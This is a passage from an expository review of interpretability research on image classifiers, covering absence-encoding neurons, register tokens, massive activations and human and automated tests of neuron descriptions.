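Only some neurons had a formula with NOT, so patches with the excluded concept should be compared with random patches on those neurons alone. There, random patches gave an average activation of 2.53 in VGG19, and patches with the excluded concept gave 2.51. In ResNet-50 both gave 0.15. The excluded concepts therefore did not suppress the neurons, as one would expect if NOT records only a lack of overlap. The comparison with the least activating patches is uneven, though, because the researchers had selected those patches for the same effect they then measured.

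The least activating patches differed significantly from random ones for all 512 neurons in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the vision transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that encoding absences is a systematic property of image classifiers.

The effect also varied with depth. In ResNet-50, whose layers fall into four stages, it was much stronger in the first and last stages than in between:

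| Stage | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Hesse and colleagues suggest that the absence of a simple pattern is already informative in early layers, that middle layers mainly build features from what is present, and that the absence of those features then matters for the final answer. They did not test this explanation.

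### Whether a neuron could fail the test

The definition excludes very little, so high counts such as 512 out of 512 were predictable. A neuron qualifies if one pattern lowers its output in one image, and any negative weight from a neuron that is sometimes active will provide such a pattern. By this definition, a filter for dark-to-light edges encodes the absence of light-to-dark edges, and InceptionV1's curve detectors encode the absence of curves that bend the other way. Both statements are true, and the second describes a real part of the curve circuit. But the high counts do not show that most neurons depend on the absence of something a person could name.

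The way the researchers chose the patches also favours a positive result. They compared the lowest responses with random ones, and the lowest members of a set are always below its average. Even a neuron with no negative weights could pass this test, because its least activating patch might be a piece of clear sky that neither excites nor suppresses it.

For the two convolutional networks, the reported activation is an average over all positions in the map. If the map has $N$ positions and the patch affects those in the set $S$, the average changes by

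$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p \in S}\big(z_{\text{new}}(p) - z_{\text{old}}(p)\big)$$

The average falls whenever the patch gives lower values than the corner it covers, even if the neuron's response to the object in the middle is unchanged. In the example with A and B, by contrast, the two inputs combine at the same position, and B cancels part of the response to A.

However, the selection and the averaging nearly guarantee only the direction of the change, not its size. The patch covers about 5% of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and random patches lowered the average by roughly 10%. A patch that merely failed to excite the neuron should not lower it by much more than that. The least activating patches lowered it by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, so the pre-activations they produced must have been strongly negative. With patches of 64 by 64 pixels, both averages fell below zero.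 At least in ResNet-50, the inhibition is real, because the convolutions have no bias and the inputs to these neurons come from a ReLU and cannot be negative. The total can therefore be negative only if active inputs have negative weights.

It is less clear how much of this inhibition reaches the rest of the network. Hesse and colleagues measured ResNet-50 before the network adds the block's input to its output and applies ReLU. The network averages over positions only after those steps. Suppose a map has four positions, each with a value of 1, and a patch changes one of them to −3. The average before ReLU falls from 1 to 0. After ReLU, the −3 becomes 0 and the average is 0.75, the same as a neutral patch with a value of 0 would give. Strong inhibition in a corner can therefore disappear before the classifier uses the result, unless it spreads to positions where the neuron is active.

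The evidence from the vision transformer is weaker. The researchers found that the class token, which the model uses for its answer, was largely insensitive to pasted patches, so they took the lowest value among all the tokens. A single low token can reduce that value, whatever happens in the rest of the image. Also, the number of "neurons", 768, matches the length of the model's token vectors, whereas each of its MLPs has 3,072 neurons. The result therefore probably describes elements of the token vector, not the neurons discussed in earlier sections.

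### Effects on the classifier's answers

Changes in predictions are better evidence of what the network uses. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues identified the neuron that mattered most for the prediction and pasted the eight image patches that activated it least around the photograph's border. This changed the prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for eight random patches.

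Most of that difference probably has nothing to do with absences. A patch that suppresses a neuron for one dog breed may show another breed's face, and the classifier may recognise the second dog. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the experiment with each neuron's activation capped at its value for the original photograph, so the patches could only remove evidence. Under this restriction, the least activating patches changed 8.2% of answers, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

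This control shows that lower activations alone can change the answer, and that the selected patches lower the relevant activations more often than random patches do. The extra effect is about one photograph in 21. Some of it may not be active inhibition, because a random patch sometimes contains something that keeps a neuron active, whereas the researchers selected patches that do not. However, they selected patches for only one neuron per photograph, and they point out that patches chosen for several neurons would probably change more answers.

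The patches that suppress these neurons suggest that inhibition helps to separate classes that look alike. Hesse and colleagues looked at neurons in ResNet-50 that accounted for at least 5% of the attribution for some class, and repeatedly found that parts of one animal excited a neuron while parts of a similar animal suppressed it. For example, one neuron that helps to identify border collies has low activations on patches showing Leonbergers, another breed of dog. The two breeds share most of their features, so a feature that only one of them has is valuable evidence both for that breed and against the other. Dogs and cars share fewer features, so telling them apart needs less of this inhibition.

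For each neuron, the researchers found eight suppressive patches and selected three that showed a single theme, so the published examples make the neurons look more consistent than they are. The full sets for two of the neurons contain several different concepts, which shows that neurons can be polysemantic in what suppresses them as well as in what excites them. As a check, the researchers gave the patches to ResNet-50 as separate images, and it assigned at least one patch in each of the three published groups to a related class, such as "German shepherd" or "squirrel monkey". The patches therefore contain something the network recognises, but the check doesn't measure how common the pattern is across neurons.

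### Removing a bias that depends on an absence

Encoded absences also matter when correcting classifiers that have learned to rely on misleading cues. In ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, benign lesions often appear next to colourful patches. A classifier trained on them may learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. A known remedy is to penalise the classifier during training whenever the attribution map for the correct class gives weight to the patch. Hesse and colleagues argue that a classifier trained this way can still treat the lack of a patch as a sign of cancer.

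To test this, they added artificial patches to all the benign images in a training set of 1,168 and to none of the malignant ones. They then extended the penalty to the attribution map for the wrong class:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda\,\frac{|A_{\text{right}}(x)\,P(x)| + |A_{\text{wrong}}(x)\,P(x)|}{|P(x)|}$$

Here $P(x)$ marks the pixels of the patch, $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the attribution maps for the two classes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The older method has only the first of the two terms. The table gives the average accuracy on benign and malignant images over five training runs:

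| Penalty | Patches on benign images only | No patches | Patches on malignant images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Map for the right class | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Maps for both classes | 89% | 81% | 59% |

Without a penalty, the classifier relied almost entirely on the patches. When the test images had none, it recognised 99% of malignant lesions but only 4% of benign ones. With the older penalty, accuracy on malignant lesions fell from 88% to 17% when the researchers put patches on them, even though the penalty seems to solve most of the problem when tested only on images without patches. With both maps in the penalty, accuracy fell from 88% to 43%.

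Hesse and colleagues conclude that their version removes the bias, since a classifier trained on images without patches also reached 81%. The last column of the table does not support so strong a claim, because a patch still changed the answer for nearly half of the malignant lesions. Hesse and colleagues do not report how the classifier trained without patches performs on malignant images with patches, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining loss comes from the bias and how much from an unfamiliar object in the picture.

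Whether this classifier relies on an absence is also partly a matter of wording. With two classes, the answer depends only on which output is larger, so a patch that subtracts 1 from the "malignant" output has the same effect on the answer as one that adds 1 to the "benign" output. The older penalty covers only additions to the "benign" output, so the classifier could still rely on the patch by subtracting from the "malignant" output. The practical lesson holds under either description, because a penalty on one output does not control what the other has learned.

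The second map had a similar advantage when only half the benign training images had patches. Accuracy when patches were placed on malignant images was then 64%, compared with 46% for the older method. In a vision transformer the gain was smaller, from 56% to 60%. The method roughly doubles the computation needed for training and requires a mask of every patch. The researchers also chose $\lambda$ by testing on images without the bias, which someone with only biased data could not do.

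### Suppression in monkey visual cortex

Neuroscientists have also found images that suppress biological neurons. *A Tale of Two Tails* (2025) reports that some natural images drive neurons in the primate visual cortex well above their usual level of activity, while others push them well below it. This challenges the common view that a visual neuron has one preferred feature and responds weakly to everything else. The researchers used a model to create images that would produce both extremes, and confirmed the effect of the suppressive ones by recording from area V4 in macaques. Predicting a neuron's responses to other images required examples from both extremes.

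*Letting the neural code speak*, which turned such images into verbal descriptions, addresses a problem the patch experiments leave open. A firing rate cannot fall below zero, so an image can visibly suppress only a neuron that is normally active. The study therefore excluded neurons that were silent for most images and looked for suppressive features in the remaining 166 of 205 V4 neurons and 343 of 438 V1 neurons. In these neurons, the least activating images had as much in common with one another as the most activating ones.

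This study's test was also stricter in one respect, because it generated new images from a description of what the suppressive images shared, whereas Hesse and colleagues inserted the very patches that had given the lowest activations. It then adjusted the new images' position, size and angle to lower the predicted response further, and did the same with random images as a control. After adjustment, the images generated from descriptions pushed 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with 13.3% for the random images, so the adjustment alone does not explain the effect. In V1 the figures were 56.6% and 23.5%. All of these responses were predicted by digital twins rather than recorded from the animals.

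The requirement for baseline activity would also exclude many artificial neurons. For example, one of InceptionV1's curve detectors outputs zero in 89% of cases. In those cases, a suppressive pattern can lower the neuron's pre-activation further without changing its output.

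## Null codes and register neurons: activity tied to no particular feature

Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues (2024), in *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*, describe activity that seems to depend on no concept at all, unlike the activity of a neuron that encodes the absence of dog snouts. They call it a null code. It occurs in parts of an image that reveal little about the main object, such as a plain wall or sky, and looks almost the same whatever those parts show.

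### A repeated pattern in token vectors

Robinson and colleagues examined four networks. Two were vision transformers of the same design, one trained to classify ImageNet and the other as part of CLIP. The third was a compact transformer (CCT) that starts with convolutions, and the fourth was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. They ran 500 COCO photographs through the CLIP model and 24 through each of the others. They studied whole vectors rather than single MLP neurons. Each vector consisted of all the elements of the token at one patch or, in ConvNeXt, all the channels at one position.

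To find vectors dominated by a few elements, they used kurtosis. For a vector $x$ with $D$ elements and mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{D}\sum_d (x_d-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_d (x_d-\bar{x})^2\right)^2} - 3$$

Elements that follow a normal distribution give a value near 0. A vector of 768 elements in which one is large and all the others are equal gives about 763.

From an intermediate layer onwards, the vectors fell into two groups. A minority had very high kurtosis and stayed at the same positions in later layers. The sparsest vectors from different photographs were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.996 in CLIP, 0.979 in CCT and 0.927 in the ImageNet transformer. In ConvNeXt, the pattern is mostly in a single channel, which Robinson and colleagues call the null channel.

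Their evidence about the code's function comes from the weights and from a side effect of layer normalisation, not from removing or editing the code to see whether the network's answers changed. In CLIP, the weights that determine where attention goes match the code more closely than those that determine what information attention carries. A few MLP neurons also have output vectors very similar to the code, so they may produce much of it.

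Layer normalisation divides each token by the standard deviation of its elements, so one huge element can shrink all the others. In a token of 768 elements with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an element of 2 stays at 2 after normalisation. If another element rises to 100, the standard deviation becomes about 3.7, and the 2 becomes about 0.5. The null code could therefore work as a mask that turns down everything else at an uninformative patch. Robinson and colleagues show this happening to one feature in CLIP, but they don't show how much the output depends on it.

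### Null codes compared with background detectors

A null code should disappear when anything informative enters the region, whereas a neuron that encodes the absence of dogs should respond only to dogs. It is harder to separate a null code from a neuron that simply detects backgrounds. The table shows what each account predicts for activity on a patch of empty sky:

| Change | Absence of dogs | Null code | Background detector |
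|---|---|---|---|
| Paste a dog onto the sky | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Paste a car onto the sky | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Train the network to recognise weather instead of objects | No clear prediction | Falls | No change |

Robinson and colleagues ran none of these tests, and they judged by eye that the code falls on uninformative regions. They argue that the code cannot represent a feature because it is the same for many different backgrounds. But a good background detector would also respond the same way to sky, grass and walls, much as a dog neuron responds to many breeds. In ConvNeXt, where the code seems to cover the whole background, the simpler explanation that it detects background remains plausible. For transformers, research on what are probably the same tokens provides better evidence against this explanation.

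### High-norm tokens

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed bright specks in maps of the class token's attention, often on empty background. In the largest DINO-v2 model, the specks matched tokens whose norm (the length of the vector) was about ten times the usual size. About 2.37% of tokens had a norm above 150, a cut-off the researchers chose by hand. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them.

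Outliers tend to form on patches that look very similar to their neighbours. But backgrounds fill far more than 2% of most photographs, so most background patches do not become outliers. In the official DINO-v2 model, outliers were also more common in certain vertical stripes of the image, a pattern that a neuron detecting only backgrounds would not produce. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the way the training code resized the position vectors.

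To find out what the outliers contain, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers on one token at a time:

| What the classifier predicts | Accuracy from an ordinary token | Accuracy from an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

Outliers thus hold less information about their own patch and more about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues propose that the network learns to recognise redundant patches, discards their contents and reuses the tokens as working memory. They therefore trained new models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The outliers disappeared from the image patches, and the success rate of an algorithm that uses DINO-v2 to find objects without labels rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset.

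### The neurons that create the outliers

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause of the outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP. They recorded the largest token norm after every attention block and every MLP, averaged over 1,000 images, and found that the outliers appeared after the MLP in layer 6. They compared the activations of that MLP's neurons at the top outlier and at a random ordinary patch. At the outlier, most neurons were close to zero, but fewer than ten were consistently high. The activation maps of these neurons matched all the outliers in an image, not just the largest.

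To automate the search, Jiang and colleagues gave every neuron $k$ in the layers before the outliers a score, its average activation at outlier positions:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i} a_k(p)$$

Here $M$ is the number of images and $O_i$ is the set of outlier positions in image $i$. For OpenCLIP, they counted tokens with a norm above 75 as outliers, searched layers up to layer 5, and kept the ten neurons with the highest scores, which they call register neurons. The score doesn't include activations elsewhere in the image, so a neuron that is highly active everywhere could also rank near the top.

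The main evidence for the neurons' role is an experiment that moves the outliers. For each register neuron, the researchers copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then acquired the large norm and drew the class token's attention, while the other patches lost theirs. The researchers could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. The same edit failed with random neurons, even when they were given the register neurons' high activations, so the effect also depends on the vector that each neuron adds to the token. The output vectors of register neurons have large weights in the same few elements, so their contributions add up there.

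The experiment shows that these neurons determine where outliers form, but it does not explain why they are active at one smooth patch and not the next. Jiang and colleagues did not examine how attention layers or position vectors contribute. They found the same mechanism in the large DINO-v2 model, where outliers appear at layer 17 and fewer than 25 of that layer's neurons have unusually high activations.

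The network also depends on the outliers. Setting these register neurons to zero lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%, which is the 20% loss in the first section's ablation example.

Moving an outlier onto a patch effectively erases the patch's contents, which is useful against misleading text. In a set of about 1,000 photographs with a wrong word written on an object, the word fooled CLIP 50.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues reduced this to 7.5% by moving the outliers onto the text. Covering the text with its average colour worked about as well (7.6%).

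### Adding an untrained token

Register neurons can also create outliers outside the image. Jiang and colleagues added a token of zeros to a trained model and moved the register neurons' activity to it. This token, called a test-time register, took on the high norms and left the image patches without outliers. OpenCLIP's accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

The researchers also trained linear classifiers on single tokens from the large DINO-v2 model:

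| Token | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class token | 85.6% |
| Outlier | 84.5% |
| Test-time register | 84.5% |
| Trained register, from a separately trained model | 83.1% |
| Central patch | 73.3% |

An outlier predicts the image's class much better than a patch in the middle of the image, where the object usually is. The test-time register predicts it equally well, although it starts empty and corresponds to no part of the image, so it must collect its information about the class inside the network, mostly through attention.

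The extra token also gives much of the benefit of training with registers. With DINO-v2, the success rate of the object-finding algorithm rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a model trained with registers. With OpenCLIP, the rate barely changed. Darcet and colleagues had also found no benefit from trained registers with OpenCLIP, apparently because the features the algorithm takes from it already filter out the outliers.

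### Massive activations as constant biases

Sun, Chen and colleagues studied the large values inside such tokens in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). Their "activations" are single elements of the residual stream, not the outputs of MLP neurons. An element counts as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median or more. They first found such values in language models, then in the large vision transformers of CLIP and DINO-v2. Each image had fewer than four. Across images, these values were always in the same elements of the vector but at different patches. They found none in MAE, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

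The values hardly vary between images. When Sun and colleagues set the two largest values in CLIP to zero, accuracy on ImageNet dropped significantly, but setting them to their averages over many images made almost no difference. Accuracy therefore depends on the values being large, but not on their carrying information about the image.

Sun and colleagues explain this through attention, because tokens with massive activations attract a large share of it. If $s$ is such a token, the output of an attention head at token $p$ is

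$$o_p = \alpha_{ps}\,v_s + \sum_{q \ne s}\alpha_{pq}\,v_q$$

where $\alpha_{pq}$ is the share of attention that $p$ gives to $q$, and $v_q$ is the vector that $q$ contributes. If $v_s$ is the same for every image, the first term works like the bias of an ordinary neuron.

This challenges the idea that registers serve as memory. Sun and colleagues took DINO-v2 models with four trained registers and replaced every register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This removed anything the registers held about the particular image, yet accuracy hardly changed:

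| Model size | Original | Registers fixed to their averages |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Base | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Giant | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Jiang and colleagues reached a similar result in OpenCLIP. They zeroed the register neurons, then gave each attention head a constant substitute for the missing outlier. With the substitute, accuracy recovered from 55.6% to 71.3%.

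These results are compatible with the success of the linear classifiers, which shows that a register contains information about the class but not that the network uses it. The network seems to need only the constant part to name objects, though other tasks might depend on the rest.

A later finding, from *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, fits less well. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) also replaced registers with averages, in the small DINO-v2 model. Replacing one of the four registers hardly changed the model's representations, but replacing a second lowered their cosine similarity to the originals to about 0.5. Perhaps the representations can change this much without harming classification, or the two studies may have computed the averages differently.

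### One phenomenon or several

In vision transformers, register neurons, massive activations and null codes are probably parts of one process. Register neurons write large values, the massive activations, into a few elements of a token. These values make the token's norm large, and because they always fall in the same elements, all such tokens share nearly the same sparse pattern, the null code. Robinson and colleagues' results fit this account, since sparser vectors in CLIP also had larger norms and a few MLP neurons had output vectors close to the null code. A direct test would be to zero the register neurons and check whether the null code disappears, but neither study reports one.

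These phenomena do not occur together in every network. ConvNeXt has no attention layers, so its null channel cannot be a bias in attention. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found massive activations in a convolutional ResNet18 and in a small MLP that recognizes handwritten digits. The MLP has neither attention nor separate image positions, so its massive activations can't mark a background region.

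Fahradyan and colleagues propose a different function. A very large input value can keep the pre-activations of many ReLU neurons far from zero, so small changes to the image switch fewer neurons on or off. In a tiny vision transformer, zeroing the four largest values lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4% and the share of answers that stayed the same under an adversarial attack from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random values had little effect on either measure. These results support a link between large values and robustness, though removing any values a network relies on could make it fragile for other reasons.

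Tokens that attract attention can also do two different jobs, which Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. The attention weights in a head must add up to one, so a head that should leave a token unchanged has to direct its attention to a token that contributes a vector close to zero. Other tokens that attract attention contribute a vector of ordinary size, which the head adds to many tokens at once. The two cases look the same in an attention map.

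Both occur in the giant DINO-v2 model, the first mostly in early and middle layers and the second in deeper ones. Fesser and colleagues confirmed the difference by editing the vectors. Zeroing the near-zero vectors changed little, but replacing them with ordinary ones was disruptive. Zeroing a vector from the other group changed the final representations considerably, while substituting the corresponding vector from another image had a much smaller effect. These vectors' contribution is therefore mostly the same from image to image, which supports Sun and colleagues' account.

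Together, these studies suggest how to tell the possible functions apart:

| Test result | Function it supports |
|---|---|
| Zeroing the token's contribution changes little | A place for unused attention |
| Zeroing it does damage, but an average from other images repairs the damage | A constant bias |
| Only the contribution from the same image works | Memory for that image |
| The activity disappears when any informative object enters the region | A null code |

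The evidence favours the first two functions in the transformers that researchers have tested this way. No one has yet tested the last function directly.

### Which models need registers

Registers are now standard in some new designs, such as *ViT-5* (2026), which puts four in every model. But in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found that the original account does not hold for every model. They confirmed the main results for the giant DINO-v2 model, but also found high-norm tokens in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The original DINO and the small and base versions of DINO-v2 had none, so size alone does not explain these tokens.

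This also weakens Varma and colleagues' conclusion that outliers mainly carry texture and background. They studied the small DINO-v2 model and selected the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms, which may have been ordinary tokens rather than outliers.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also warn that a speck in an attention map is not always a high-norm token. In the large DINO-v2 model, they saw specks without matching high norms in the final layer. The choice of layer may explain this. Jiang and colleagues found that the norms in this model drop in the last layer, so they identified outliers one layer earlier.

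DINO-v2 models with registers scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on ImageNet classification than models without them, at all four sizes. The small and base models have no outliers to remove, so the gain may have another cause. Jiang and colleagues point out that models with and without registers come from separate training runs, which could account for small differences.

The original explanation fits poorly with hierarchical transformers, which process the image at several resolutions. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested two, Swin and PVT. In Swin, high-norm tokens were slightly better than ordinary ones for reconstructing the pixels of their patch, the opposite of what Darcet and colleagues found in DINO-v2. In PVT, high-norm tokens predicted their position with 100% accuracy but predicted the image's class less accurately than ordinary tokens did (63.5% against 69.3%). These tokens do not seem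 to store information about the whole image, so there is less reason to expect registers to replace them.

Even where registers remove the outliers, they may leave the underlying problem in place. Fesser and colleagues found that registers in the giant DINO-v2 model took over both jobs of the tokens that attract attention, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also concludes that registers move the effect without eliminating it. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, looked for the patch whose token was most similar to the class token, and recorded how often it lay inside the box around the object:

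| Network | High-norm tokens | Most similar patch lies on the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet classifier | No | 68.4% |
| Transformer classifier | Yes | 42.7% |
| Transformer classifier with registers | No | 41.5% |
| OpenCLIP transformer | Yes | 39.8% |
| OpenCLIP transformer with registers | No | 37.6% |

For the ResNet, which has no class token, they used the average over all positions. Registers removed the high norms, but the patch most similar to the class token still lay outside the object in most images. Shi and colleagues attribute this to "lazy aggregation", in which training rewards only the right answer for the whole image and attention lets information about the object spread to the many background tokens. As evidence, they hid the half of the patches whose tokens were most similar to the class token, and the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The pixels in those patches were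 therefore of little use, even though their tokens resembled the summary of the image. Since a token can be informative inside the network even when its region of the picture is not, the "null" in null code can describe only the picture.

Shi and colleagues reduced the problem by restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a small transformer. The most similar patch then lay on the object in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

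## Tests of whether a neuron's description is right

A correct description of a neuron should let someone predict how the neuron will respond to new images. Many of the descriptions in earlier sections were never tested this way, because a person or a program chose them to fit a handful of top-activating images. Since 2020, researchers have tested both the images people use to understand neurons and the labels programs write for neurons.

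### Predicting activations from example images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people two photographs, one that activated a neuron in InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and asked which was the strong one. As a guide, participants saw reference images that drove the neuron to its two extremes, either photographs or synthetic images made by feature visualisation.

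In the first experiment, ten people picked the more activating photograph 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Photographs also made them more confident and, on correct answers, almost four seconds faster. This surprised the researchers, who had included photographs only as a baseline. In a second experiment, 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When they had just one strongly activating reference image, their scores fell to 73% and 64%. People who knew convolutional networks well did not do significantly better than others.

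Photographs may have had an unfair advantage over feature visualisations, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that the aim is to explain how neurons respond to natural images. But Olah and colleagues claim a different advantage for feature visualisation, that it isolates what causes a neuron to activate.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim on 323 people recruited online. They took photographs that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies of each, covering a different part of each copy with a grey or coloured square. One square lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more, which should be easy for anyone who knows what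 the neuron responds to. They were right 68% of the time when given synthetic images for reference, 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference, and 60% with none. The synthetic images were therefore not noticeably more helpful than photographs for understanding what causes a neuron to activate.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports that larger networks were no easier to understand in the two-photograph task, even though they have more neurons and could give each feature its own. The study collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, covering 767 neurons in nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 and 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network. None was easier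 than InceptionV1, the oldest, and people scored slightly lower on the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer.

Those scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the test images are the ones in ImageNet that activate the neuron most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers also used less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. The harder test would be unfair if weaker activations had different causes from the strongest ones. Zimmermann and colleagues think this unlikely because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. That is weak evidence, since activations with several causes could have the same distribution. Whether or not the causes differ, the most extreme images are a poor guide to the rest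 of a neuron's activity.

### An automated version of the test

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each test image $q$, their program takes its average similarity $s$ to the strongly activating references, $E^+$, and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones, $E^-$:

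$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

The estimated probability of a correct choice between the strongly activating image $q^+$ and the weakly activating image $q^-$ is then

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. Suppose that $q^+$ has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets, and $q^-$ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the program favours the right image. A neuron's score is the average probability over 20 such pairs.

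The scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual neurons, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. As a stronger test, the researchers picked the 42 untested neurons that the program rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest in each of two networks, then tested 236 people on them. Accuracy was high on the neurons rated easy and low on those rated hard.

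Paying people to score the 70 million neurons in 835 networks would have cost over a billion dollars. The program gave the networks average scores from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained themselves, the average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

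A program that scores neurons by comparing the appearance of the images that activate them could give a low score to a neuron with a clear meaning. For example, CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs, drawings and written names, which look quite different from one another.

### Feature visualisations unrelated to normal behaviour

People may also do worse with synthetic images because these images can be misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a neuron's visualisation has nothing to do with its response to photographs. Suppose that neuron $F$ responds to feathers and neuron $D$ to doughnuts. The researchers added a classifier, $E$, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of image that arises during feature visualisation. They then combined the three into a new neuron:

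$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

Here $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualisation, $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The neuron therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

With such circuits throughout the last layer of InceptionV1, the researchers could give each neuron the visualisation of another class, or the *Mona Lisa*. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50 they needed no classifier. Synthetic images activate neurons much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units with biases so negative that photographs never activated them. All 512 neurons in a layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

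These networks show that a visualisation can be wrong, but researchers had to alter them deliberately, and the experiment does not suggest that ordinary training produces such circuits. The result matters in practice mainly for audits, because a company that wanted to hide what its model responds to could mislead an inspector who relied on feature visualisation.

Geirhos and colleagues separately tested an ordinary, unmodified InceptionV1. They made a visualisation for each output neuron, such as the one for cats, and ran it through the network. In each layer, they compared the resulting activations with those produced by photographs of the same class. Throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations matched about as poorly as those for photographs of two different classes. The match improved only in the last third.

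Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. This goes further than their evidence, which covers one visualisation method and only output neurons. A synthetic image could also contain the right features but lack the background and lighting of a photograph, and so activate many early neurons differently. However, the mismatch extends to layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should produce activity similar to that produced by other pictures of cats. The human experiments suggest that visualisations are partly informative, since 82% accuracy would be impossible if they revealed nothing about responses to photographs. The findings about InceptionV1's curve detectors are fairly safe, because they also rest on drawings, ordinary photographs and a network built by hand.

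Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values guarantees almost nothing about its other values. For example, two functions on the numbers from 0 to 1 can both start at 0 and end at 1, while one stays near 0 until just before the end and the other jumps to nearly 1 right after the start. The proof applies to neural networks in general and even to much simpler functions. A visualisation could still be informative about a particular neuron. The researchers recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

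### Describers tested on known functions

Written descriptions are hard to grade because nobody knows the right answer for most neurons. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) therefore tested systems that write descriptions on more than 2,000 functions they had defined themselves. The functions take numbers or text, not images, but some imitate neurons. In 140, a language model rates how closely a word relates to a hidden topic, such as road transport. Another 60 respond to either of two topics, as a polysemantic neuron might. Others follow a rule with an exception, such as naming the capital of any country outside South America.

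The describers were language models, and the best was GPT-4. It worked either as an agent that chose its own inputs, or from a fixed set of examples in the manner of MILAN, or with both. To mark a description, another model read it and chose which of three examples it fitted, so guessing would score 33%:

| Functions | Own inputs | Fixed examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 56% | 89% | 89% |
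| Factual relations | 78% | 74% | 92% |

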